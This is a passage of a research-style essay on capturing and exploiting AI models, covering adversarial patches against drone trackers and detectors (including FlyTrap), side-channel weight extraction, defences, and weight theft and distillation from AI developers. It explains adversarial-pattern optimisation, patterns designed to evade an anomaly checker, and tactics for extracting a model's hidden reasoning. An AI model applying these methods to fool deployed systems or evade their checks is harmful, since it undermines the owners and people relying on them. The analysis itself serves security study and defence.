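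TEE.fail is probably less useful to an army that overruns a command post than to someone with quiet access to a machine that its owner still trusts. Installing the device normally requires switching the server off, which clears its memory. If the server needs a key from its owner to restart, an owner who knows about the capture can refuse to provide it.

Intel considers such physical attacks out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigation, for the same reason. An army that used these products to resist a captor would be relying on protection that neither company claims to offer.

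### Defences and what they cost

Encrypted storage adds almost no weight and delays start-up only slightly. Its main drawback is that it can make a drone less reliable, depending on where the key is kept. Operators could load the key just before launch and have it erased when power fails, so that a crashed drone would contain no key. But a brief power fault in flight would leave the drone unable to restart its model. Keeping the key in the chip avoids this problem, but a captor could then try to find it.

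Secure start-up makes a device run only software that carries its owner's digital signature. It would stop a captor from loading his own programs, as TPUXtract requires. It requires little processing, but soldiers can no longer change the software in the field without a signed update, and a mistake in the signing process can disable a whole fleet. The start-up code also has to be free of serious flaws. In 2018 researchers disclosed one in Nvidia's Tegra X1, a chip used in the Nintendo Switch and an early Jetson board. The flaw was in permanent code, so Nvidia could not repair chips it had already sold.

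Erasure on tampering is proven in one setting, the security modules where banks keep cryptographic keys. These modules erase themselves if someone breaks into the case, and independent laboratories test them against a US government standard. Drones are a harsher environment because they vibrate, freeze and land hard, none of which should set off the tamper sensors. The erasing circuit also needs its own battery, because the main one may be dead or gone by the time anyone opens the case. For the Dive-LD that Iran captured, there are only second-hand claims of automatic wiping and no public test results.

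Against side channels, BarraCUDA's authors suggest shielding, added noise, shuffling the order of the multiplications, and masking. Shielding adds weight and does little once a captor has opened the case. Masking hides each weight by splitting it into two parts that change randomly from run to run:

w · x = w₁ · x + w₂ · x, where w₁ + w₂ = w

Neither part reveals the weight on its own. The device has to do at least twice as many multiplications, and the overhead for the steps between layers can be higher. A small recognition model might need 0.6 trillion operations a second instead of 0.3 trillion, which a Jetson Orin could still manage. The module could not handle the extra work for a large model that already uses its full capacity. The team suggested these measures without testing them on the Jetsons, and considered protecting such devices an open problem. Nvidia acknowledged the findings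 and advised users to prevent physical access, but this advice is of little help once a drone has been lost.

Designers can also run the model inside a TEE on the device. Running the whole model there usually slows it down, so some schemes protect only a few layers. *Amulet* (2025) points out that this leaves the other layers completely exposed.

Since 1999, the US Defense Department has had a policy on anti-tamper, meaning design features that delay, prevent or detect the exploitation of equipment in hostile hands. Its 2015 directive is meant to hinder countermeasures, unintended transfer of technology and alteration of captured systems. Each weapons programme has to identify which of its technologies are critical enough to protect. The directive is broad enough to cover model weights, but the detailed guidance is not public, so outsiders can't tell how programmes treat them. In 2004 the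 Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that anti-tamper measures had raised costs in the programmes it contacted and delayed some of them, and that adding protection late caused more difficulty. The budget for a cheap attack drone leaves little room for such measures, but even a modest delay helps an owner who replaces the model every few months.

The surest way to prevent a captor from extracting a model is to keep it off the vehicle. A drone can instead send its pictures to a server that runs the model and sends back instructions. The drone then needs a radio link, which can give away its position and which an enemy can jam. The link also adds a delay: a signal takes about half a second to travel through a high-orbit satellite to a server and back, and a drone flying at 40 metres a second covers 20 metres in that time. Low-orbit satellites nearly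 eliminate the delay, but an enemy can still jam the link.

Designers can compromise by keeping the large model at home and giving the drone a smaller one that recognises only what the mission requires. The smaller model will probably make more mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, and a captor can still learn from it what that drone was looking for.

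## Experiments on using a captured model to defeat the system it came from

A captor who recovers a drone's model can search it for a way to hide from every other drone that carries the same model. Naxos exploited the fixed wavelength of one British radar, and the captor looks for something just as predictable in how the model processes images.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model misreads it. In a famous case, a vision model classified a 3D-printed turtle with a special pattern as a rifle. An army can't normally edit the images inside an enemy drone, so it would have to alter the scene, for example by fixing a printed sheet to the roof of a vehicle.

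### Searching for a pattern

In training, engineers hold the pictures fixed and adjust the weights to reduce the model's error. An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to make the model fail:

P* = arg min over P of the average over x and t of s( f( A(x, P, t), w ) )

Here P is the pattern, written as a list of pixel colours, and P* is the best one. x is a picture of the scene, and t is a set of viewing conditions such as angle and light. A(x, P, t) is the picture with the pattern in place under those conditions. f is the model, w is its weights, and s is its confidence that the object is there. The attacker averages over many pictures and conditions because he can't choose where the drone will be when it takes a picture.

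An attacker who has the weights can use the same calculus as in training. One backward pass through the model gives ∂s/∂P, the rate at which the confidence changes with each colour value in the pattern, and takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. With only black-box access, the simplest method is to change one value at a time and run the model again. A pattern of 200 by 160 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 96,000 values. A device that handles 30 pictures a second would need 53 minutes to estimate all the rates once for one picture, and 37 days for a search of 1,000 steps. The device would also have to report its confidence, which a weapon might not do.

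An attacker can shorten the search by using a simpler pattern. *ColorFD* (2026), a black-box attack on detectors for overhead images, used patches of plain colour and did about as well as the white-box attacks in the same comparison, but its physical test used four model aircraft and a fixed camera. More often, an attacker without the weights relies on what researchers call transfer. They train or download a similar model, design the pattern on it and hope the pattern also works on the target.

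### How much the weights add

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), measures how much an attacker gains from having a model's weights. The test used a simple model that labelled small pictures with 73 per cent accuracy. An attacker with the weights cut its accuracy to 8 per cent. An attacker who lacked the weights and the training data, and guessed the model's design wrongly, still cut it to 18 per cent.

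The gap can be much wider in object detection, where a model has to find things in a scene as well as name them. *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) describes a test on 500 photographs with slightly altered pixels. An attack built with one detector's weights cut that detector's average precision, a score that penalises both missed objects and false alarms, from 33.5 per cent to 0.02 per cent. The same attack cut a second detector's score only from 53.7 per cent to 43.3 per cent. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) reports a much smaller loss of effectiveness on transfer. Its attack succeeded about 93 per cent of the time with the weights and between 74 and 84 per cent of the time when transferred to three other detectors. An older method succeeded 16 per cent of the time in the same transfer test.

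*Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) describes an attack that makes tracking software confuse the identities of moving objects. The attack worked in every simulated scenario against the tracker whose workings the attacker knew, but its success against other trackers varied.

How well an attack transfers depends in large part on how closely the two models are related. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared 3,540 pairings of 60 detectors of faked images and found that attacks transferred better between detectors that shared a core network or training data. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) reports a similar pattern among trackers with a common design history. In *Distractors are the Real Enemy* (2026), attacks transferred between five trackers built on the same base model, and between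 larger and smaller versions of it. However, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) found that patches also transferred between YOLO, a popular family of fast detectors, and a detector of quite different design.

Captured weights are therefore less useful to a rival when the owner has adapted a well-known public model than when the owner's model is unusual, because the rival could guess the public model's family and download a related model without capturing anything.

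### FlyTrap

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), presented at a security conference in February 2026, tested a physical attack on drones that follow a person by camera. The drone's software draws a box around the person, and the drone moves forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. The person opens an umbrella printed with a pattern that makes the software draw a smaller box. The drone then comes closer, as if the person had moved away, and sometimes gets near enough for someone to net or hit it.

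The team first attacked four trackers whose weights it had. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone forward until the box returned to its original size. From seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres, every pattern brought the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, but four of those distances were already within range if the starting points were a metre apart. It is better evidence that two patterns, designed to keep working as the drone approached, brought it within half a metre every time, while the simpler patterns never did.

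The patterns designed for close approach transferred worst to trackers they did not target. In tests on recorded video, they averaged 54 per cent on a strict measure of success against the tracker they targeted, but 4 per cent against the others. The simpler patterns averaged 34 per cent against the tracker they targeted and 13 per cent against the others.

The team then tried its umbrellas on three commercial drones whose AI models it did not know, with ten flights for each drone. Only one umbrella worked, which had a simple pattern that looks rather like a standing person. The DJI Mini 4 Pro, starting 12 metres away, came within 9 metres in six flights and within 6 metres in three, and never crashed. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1 follow from about 2 metres. The Neo crashed in six flights and the X1 in eight. The team told the manufacturers, and DJI confirmed to Military.com that it had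 been told, according to *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method*.

Access to any model's weights may not have contributed much to this success. In the video tests, a plain photograph of the person the drone was following scored 36 per cent, slightly better than the simpler patterns. The photograph's score fell to 13 per cent when both the person and the place were new, while the close-approach patterns still scored 34 per cent. But an attacker who knows whom the drone will follow, and where, could print a photograph without capturing anything.

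### From the computer to the field

Distance weakens these attacks because the camera has to resolve the pattern. A sheet of width s at distance d covers about

n = F · s / d

pixels, where F is the camera's focal length expressed in pixels. If F is 1,500, a sheet one metre wide covers 50 pixels at 30 metres, 25 at 60 metres and only 5 at 300.

Zhang and colleagues encountered this limit when they attached patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. Patches designed with full knowledge of three detectors had cut detection to nearly zero in software tests. In the field, they disrupted detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres). The team thought hiding something from a distant reconnaissance aircraft might take patches the size of football fields.

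Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, had more success at greater heights. They put printed sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on car roofs, again with full knowledge of the detector. From 40 metres up, the detector's confidence fell to between 20 and 34 per cent of normal. From 60 metres, it fell to 21 per cent in shade, but in sunlight it fell only to 51 per cent in one test and 75 per cent in another. Strips laid around the car worked best in simulation, where they reduced confidence to 14 per cent of normal, but in the street they reduced it only to 43 and 75 per cent.

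Some of the effect required no knowledge of the model. In Woo and Lee's simulations, placing a randomly patterned sheet on the roof cut average precision from 56 per cent to 20 per cent, and the optimised pattern cut it to 6 per cent. An army might get much of the benefit by covering its vehicles with ordinary patterned tarpaulins.

*The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports that attacks using printed traffic signs succeeded close to 80 per cent of the time when the attacker had the model's weights. The success rate was similar across the viewing angles tested but fell as the camera moved farther away.

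Video also gives a detector many chances to spot a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even a patch that works in 99 per cent of frames would leave the vehicle detectable every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second, since 1 / (0.01 × 30) ≈ 3.3. This treats each frame as a separate trial, but neighbouring frames look almost alike, so a patch that fools one will probably fool the next, and the real gaps between detections could be longer. An attack drone flying at 40 metres a second covers the last 30 metres in under a second, so a pattern that works only at that range would probably take effect too late.

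*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) supports the National Academies committee's view that ordinary hacking is often a better option than AI-specific attacks, at least for an attacker with network access.

DARPA's *SABER* describes a programme by the US Defense Department's research agency to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. The team is to measure how attacks affect autonomous ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years. The agency says that earlier tests took place in conditions far more controlled than a battlefield, and that the operational risks "remain largely unknown". The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that researchers had not fully explored how an adversary might combine different kinds of attack.

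### What the model reveals about its owner

A captor can also learn from a model without designing any patterns. The list of objects it recognises shows what the owner wants to find or destroy, as the Molniya's did. The captor can then test it on photographs of his own vehicles, decoys and camouflage and note which ones it misses. The National Academies committee gives the example of a model trained without pictures from freezing weather, which will be inaccurate in the cold. A captor who discovered such a gap could move his vehicles on cold days. This kind of testing needs only black-box access, and weaknesses found this way should carry over from the computer to the field better than a delicate printed pattern.

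Traces of the training pictures are harder to recover. In one kind of inversion attack, the attacker adjusts a picture until the model is as confident as possible that it shows a particular thing. In 2015 researchers used this method to reconstruct recognisable faces from small face recognisers, which had a separate label for each person. The label "tank" covers many different tanks, so the same method would probably produce a blurred mixture of them. In 2022 researchers at Israel's Weizmann Institute recovered actual training pictures from the weights of small networks, each trained on only about 500 pictures. Recovering frames from a recogniser trained on thousands of hours of footage should be far harder, because each frame has much less influence on the weights.

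A captor who already has a piece of footage can sometimes test whether the owner trained the model on it, since models tend to make smaller errors on their training images. The test might expose a leak or a source of video, but it won't produce footage the captor lacks.

### How the owner can respond

The quickest response is to change the model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a fix takes days to weeks, distributing the software takes hours, and training personnel takes weeks. They say the time needed to notice an attack varies widely, though a missing drone is an obvious warning.

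Retraining a model after it has been captured may do little to protect it. In the RAND picture test, one attacker had the design and the training data but not the weights, and trained a substitute model. A captor would be in a similar position if the owner had retrained the model on the same data. The attack cut accuracy by 63 percentage points, compared with 65 for the attacker with the actual weights. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) tested retraining more directly, using patches meant to hide people from detectors. In simulation, all the patches transferred well to retrained versions of the same detectors, presumably because models trained on the same pictures learn similar patterns.

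Retraining works much better if the owner adds examples of the attack to the training pictures. Zhang and colleagues simulated metal reflectors on vehicles, which cut a radar-image model's precision from 57 per cent to 32. Retraining the model on pictures with reflectors raised its precision to 56 per cent. *REAP* (2022) tested patches on road signs. Against a detector trained to resist such patches, an attacker who had its weights succeeded 5 per cent of the time with a general patch and 16 per cent with one tailored to each sign. Against a second detector, the rates were 18 and 28 per cent.

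The owner of a captured model also has its weights, so it can train the model against likely attacks before a captor tries them. But the National Academies committee warned that such training often lowers ordinary performance and does not protect against new kinds of attack. Too much of this training might also let a captor work out which attacks the owner had expected.

An owner could also spread different models across its fleet. If k models are equally common and a captor has one of them, his attack succeeds against a randomly chosen drone with probability

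a / k + b · (1 − 1/k)

where a is the success rate with the weights and b the rate after transfer. With four models and the scores of FlyTrap's close-approach patterns (a = 0.54, b = 0.04), this gives 16 per cent. With rates like those in the 2024 detector study (a = 0.93, b = 0.80), it gives 83 per cent, and the variety has bought very little.

The models therefore need to differ in more than their weights, but dividing the training data among them leaves less for each. Zhang and colleagues split the data into three and trained a separate model on each part, so that the owner could replace a stolen model with another. Under a black-box attack, these weaker models got only 10 to 12 per cent of pictures right, compared with 18 per cent for one model trained on all the data. Choosing designs that better resist attack may help more. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time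 object detection* (2024) tested 280 patches on 28 detectors and found YOLOv9 and YOLOv10, then the newest, the most resistant. A version of YOLOv9 also performed best in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), although transferred camouflage still reduced its average precision by a mean of 0.18. An owner can load a spare model within hours, but has to train and test it beforehand.

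Combining sensors makes a drone harder for a captor to fool, because a printed pattern that fools a camera won't fool a radar. This is usually the slowest countermeasure, since most drones would need new hardware, and a cheap one like the Molniya carries only video cameras. The software also has to combine the sensor data well. In 2018 an Uber test car with cameras, radar and laser sensors killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, its software changed its classification of her at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her movement.

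Software that checks a tracker's output for odd behaviour is quicker to add, but a captor who recovers the drone may recover the checker too. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the checker PercepGuard flagged 61 per cent of attacks that used ordinary FlyTrap patterns, but only 3 per cent of those that used patterns the team had designed to evade it.

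## What has been stolen from AI developers so far

The most capable AI models run in data centres, so a rival cannot recover one from a crash site. It has to steal from the developer or learn from the model's answers. Little is publicly known about stolen weights. Much more is known about stolen designs, because a few thefts have gone to trial. There are many accusations of copying answers, some from governments, but little of the evidence is public.

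### Model weights

The two best-known losses of weights were leaks. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and offered them to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies had already spread too widely for that to work. At two bytes per weight, the largest model takes up 130 gigabytes and takes about three hours to download on a 100-megabit home connection.

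A model from the French developer Mistral leaked in January 2024. An anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-weight model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. People who tried it noticed that it answered much like one of Mistral's models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old model. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning it stored each weight with fewer bits, which makes the file smaller and the answers slightly worse.

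Neither leak has any known connection to a government, but a state could still benefit because anyone could download the files. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's main research academy, described a military chatbot they had built on a 13-billion-weight version of Llama. It is unclear whether they used the leaked files or a version Meta later released openly.

Few cases of malicious actors stealing model weights are known, according to Alper's Reuters report *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (2026). It covers letters that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote at the end of September 2026 to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain unlawful access to the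 companies' weights, and for details of their defences. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and none appears to have published an answer since.

The shortage of known cases is weak evidence that thefts are rare, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Suppose that thieves have succeeded N times, that owners discover a share d of the thefts, and that a share q of those discovered become public. If the thefts are independent, the chance that the public has heard of none is

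(1 − dq)^N

If owners discover one in five thefts and one in four of those discoveries becomes public, there is a 60 per cent chance that the public would not know about any of ten thefts. These rates are guesses, but the chance that a discovered theft becomes public can certainly be low. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its AI designs from employees' discussions, but did not get into the systems where it builds its models. OpenAI told its staff that April. It did not tell the FBI, because executives believed the hacker was a private individual, and the public learned of the breach only in July 2024, from the New York Times.

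American companies and agencies accuse several Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Those developers probably don't have the models' weights, because with the weights they could generate as many answers as they liked on their own computers. A Chinese intelligence service might still have the weights and prefer not to share them.

### Designs and know-how

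The fullest account of a theft from an AI developer comes from the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. Starting in May 2022, he spent about a year moving confidential material to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors said he got past Google's monitoring by pasting text and diagrams into the Notes app on his work laptop and exporting them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. Figures for how much he took vary with what is counted. The Justice Department's indictment of February 2025 alleged that he took more than 1,000 unique files. At trial, a prosecutor spoke of over 14,000 files, and the evidence covered more than 2,000 pages of confidential information.

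The trade secrets described the hardware and software that Google uses to train and run large models. *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) lists the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems built from graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The list includes no model weights, so someone who received the files would still have had to build the supercomputer and train a model on it.

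Ding apparently intended to do the first part himself. By early 2023 he was setting up a company in China, Zhisuan, while still working for Google. A document he circulated that November mentioned experience with Google's platform and included the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* (2026). Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting the company, an intern used his Google identity card to make it look as if Ding was at the office.

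In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Unlike the theft charges, the espionage charges required prosecutors to prove that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* (2026) explains. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that they had not proved this and threw out the seven espionage counts, as Reuters reported in *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). His order concerned what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, when he was uploading the files. Some of the most striking evidence of a link to the state is from late 2023, when Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and promised to help bring China's computing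 infrastructure up to international standards.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* (2026) reports that the usual range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for the seriousness of the theft. American sentencing rules tie the punishment for theft largely to financial loss, so a range that low suggests the court attributed little measurable loss to him. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing to restore the espionage counts and Ding is appealing against his conviction.

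The US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese entities on 19 October, without waiting for the appeals, as Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports. One was MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that the department says gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing. China's commerce ministry said that the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets. The department found that Zhisuan knowingly took part in or benefited from the theft, but this is an administrative finding, which prosecutors have not had to prove at a trial of the company.

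There is little evidence that China gained any capability from the stolen files. Zhisuan developed a software platform to help train AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026), but there is no public sign that it built the supercomputer Ding had described to investors. Other people may have obtained the files and made better use of them.

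Two earlier cases involved self-driving cars. Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer in Google's programme, took confidential files when he left to found a company that Uber soon bought. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and, according to the Justice Department, called the theft the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen. President Trump pardoned Levandowski five months later. Xiaolang Zhang, who worked on Apple's car project, told Apple he planned to join the carmaker XPeng. The FBI arrested him in 2018 as he was about to fly to China. He pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets and was sentenced in 2024 to about four months. Prosecutors charged neither man with economic espionage.

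All three men were employees whom the FBI could arrest in the United States. A foreign intelligence officer who broke into a company over the internet would probably never stand trial, so court records can't show how often that happens.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a model called the student trains on answers from another model, called the teacher. The student is usually a competent language model from the start, either an open-weight model the rival has downloaded or one it has trained on a large body of text.

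The rival first writes prompts about the skill it wants, such as finding faults in computer code, and sends them to the teacher model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example prompt that tells Claude, the company's model, to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete and transparent reasoning. Any customer might send such a prompt, but a distiller sends tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts.

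The rival then throws out the bad answers. For code this is fairly easy, because a computer can run each program and see whether it works. The student trains on the rest by trying to predict the teacher's answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. The loss for an answer is

L = − Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token the teacher generated at position t, and p is the probability the student assigned to that token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token adds 2.3 to the loss, L, if the student gave it a 10 per cent chance, and 0.7 if the student gave it 50 per cent. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower L, just as it does for a drone's recognition model.

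A model's answers are more useful for training another model if they include the reasoning, because the second model can then learn the steps as well as the result. Many developers therefore hide their models' raw reasoning or show only a summary. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

A teacher model can also grade the student model's work. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned high scores. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude give these scores. The student can discover solutions that the teacher never wrote, so a good grader could in principle help the student overtake the teacher.

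Distillation is not improper in itself. Toner (2026), a policy researcher, told the US Senate that big AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, such as Google's Gemini Flash, and that academics use the technique on commercial models. The objection is to doing it without permission, since American developers' terms generally forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. Anthropic alleged only breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions, although Fortune (2026) described the accusation as one of violating "corporate law". At least one American company has also done it. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026) notes OpenAI's statement that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination to using OpenAI's output to train models at his company xAI.

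### The accusations against Chinese developers

Anthropic published the most specific figures on 23 February 2026. It said that three Chinese developers had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
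| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, tool use |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the developers had reached Claude through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. Anthropic traced the campaigns through network addresses, shared payment methods and data attached to the requests. In Moonshot's case, that data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic was still watching MiniMax's campaign when it released a new Claude model, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

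This is Anthropic's account of its competitors, and the company has not published the logs. It also supports limits on chip sales to China and argued for them in the same post. But the details are specific enough that a serious error would be embarrassing, and Anthropic says other companies saw some of the same activity on their own services.

OpenAI had made a similar complaint that month in a memo to the House select committee on China, accusing DeepSeek and others of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", according to Mahmood's written testimony to the committee. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale campaigns", Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

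In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued the most detailed official finding, a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and says the campaigns have involved billions of tokens across millions of requests since at least late 2024. It calls distillation the critical core of these firms' development. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them.

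Parts of the advisory are careless. It says DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train two of its own, V3 and R1. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve came out. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were released in August and September 2025, after the stated period ended. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and got the dates wrong. The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away under a licence that allows almost any use. These slips don't refute the main finding, which presumably rests on intelligence and company records, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly which models were used to train which.

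The advisory also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation. That criticism is fair, but DeepSeek's technical report did say that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. Much of the press coverage ignored this qualification.

The agencies advise developers to look for accounts that run nonstop or that reach their maximum use as soon as they open. They also suggest secretly giving suspected distillers worse answers or, as Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports, switching them to a weaker model. This could spoil a training set if the distiller didn't notice, but according to the advisory, distillers already test the quality of what they receive. An honest customer flagged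 by mistake would also get poor answers without knowing why.

### How much capability passes

In early experiments in 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley trained open models of up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the imitations' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the imitations had mainly picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style. On tests of skills that the training answers did not cover well, they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. Starting from a better base model helped much more than adding more ChatGPT answers.

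Distillation works far better for step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek provided the clearest comparison itself, in its January 2025 paper on R1. It trained a 32-billion-weight open model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared largely with R1, a model about twenty times larger. It also trained a model of the same size by large-scale reinforcement learning, without a teacher's answers. The scores are percentages:

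| Model | Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student trained on R1's answers | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Same size, no teacher | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The student came within ten points of its teacher on each test and did much better than the model that learned alone. DeepSeek had advantages over an outsider because it owned the teacher and could see all its reasoning. But a project led by Stanford researchers in 2025 needed only 1,000 examples with reasoning from a Google model to raise a similar Alibaba model from 27 to 50 per cent on the same mathematics contest. So few examples were enough because Alibaba had already taught the model a great deal of mathematics. The examples mostly taught it to work through a problem at length before answering.

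These results make Anthropic's figures hard to interpret. If the average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 300 million tokens, or 0.002 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which it trained V3. But 150,000 is nearly a fifth of the number of examples that transformed the 32-billion-weight student, and MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are sixteen times the number used to train that student. The value of the exchanges depends on how good the answers are and how far the student lags behind its teacher. The experiments used students with a lot to learn. A developer whose model is already close to Claude has less to gain from each answer, and mostly on tasks where Claude is still clearly ahead, which is presumably why the campaigns concentrated on coding and the use of software tools.

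DeepSeek denied the central accusation about R1 to the reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. It said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the underlying model had trained on web pages, some of which would have contained text written by other companies' AI. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face researcher who reviewed the paper, found the denial fairly convincing because other laboratories had reached high performance with reinforcement learning alone. The table above gives some reason for caution, since the small model that learned alone did much worse than the one with a teacher, but R1 was far larger and could learn more by itself.

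In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China concluded that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". A finding in the report's foreword fits this conclusion poorly. An American developer found that the newest open model from Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) could build complete cyber attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu can hardly have distilled Mythos Preview through ordinary customer accounts. It might have learned some of the skill from other American models, since the September advisory accuses it of distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but it must have developed the rest itself or found it elsewhere.

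### The dispute over Kimi K3

The argument was most heated over Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot that performed almost as well as the best American models. Zimmermann (2026), in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*, reported its release on 17 July. Within days, Kratsios said the US government had evidence that Moonshot had improperly accessed American models to build it, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, according to Shepard and Eastland in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* (2026). Both men called distillation stealing. China denied that its developers had used distillation unfairly and threatened to retaliate against any penalties.

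The September advisory was more specific, and said that Moonshot had extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. But Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 on 9 June, only a little over five weeks before K3 appeared. Developers normally spend months on the main stage of training a model of this size, so unless Moonshot had access much earlier, Fable 5's answers can only have shaped the final stages. The experiments with small student models suggest that those stages matter a good deal for coding and reasoning. Moonshot had also been distilling older American models since at least mid-2025, according to the advisory, and could have used those models' answers at any point in K3's training.

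Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* (2026) acknowledges that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of K3's advanced abilities came from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity. It argues that chips matter more, and cites Kratsios's claim that Moonshot trained K3 on advanced Nvidia chips it had smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. To measure distillation's share properly, someone would have to train K3 again without the answers from American models and compare the two versions. Only Moonshot has the data to do that, and it would have no reason to publish the result if the second version turned out much worse.

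Outsiders can look for signs that a model was trained on another model's outputs, such as the other model's characteristic phrases or a tendency to call itself Claude. But the web now contains so much text written by American models that a Chinese model could pick up both traits there, without anyone having opened a fraudulent account.

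## How well model weights are protected against states

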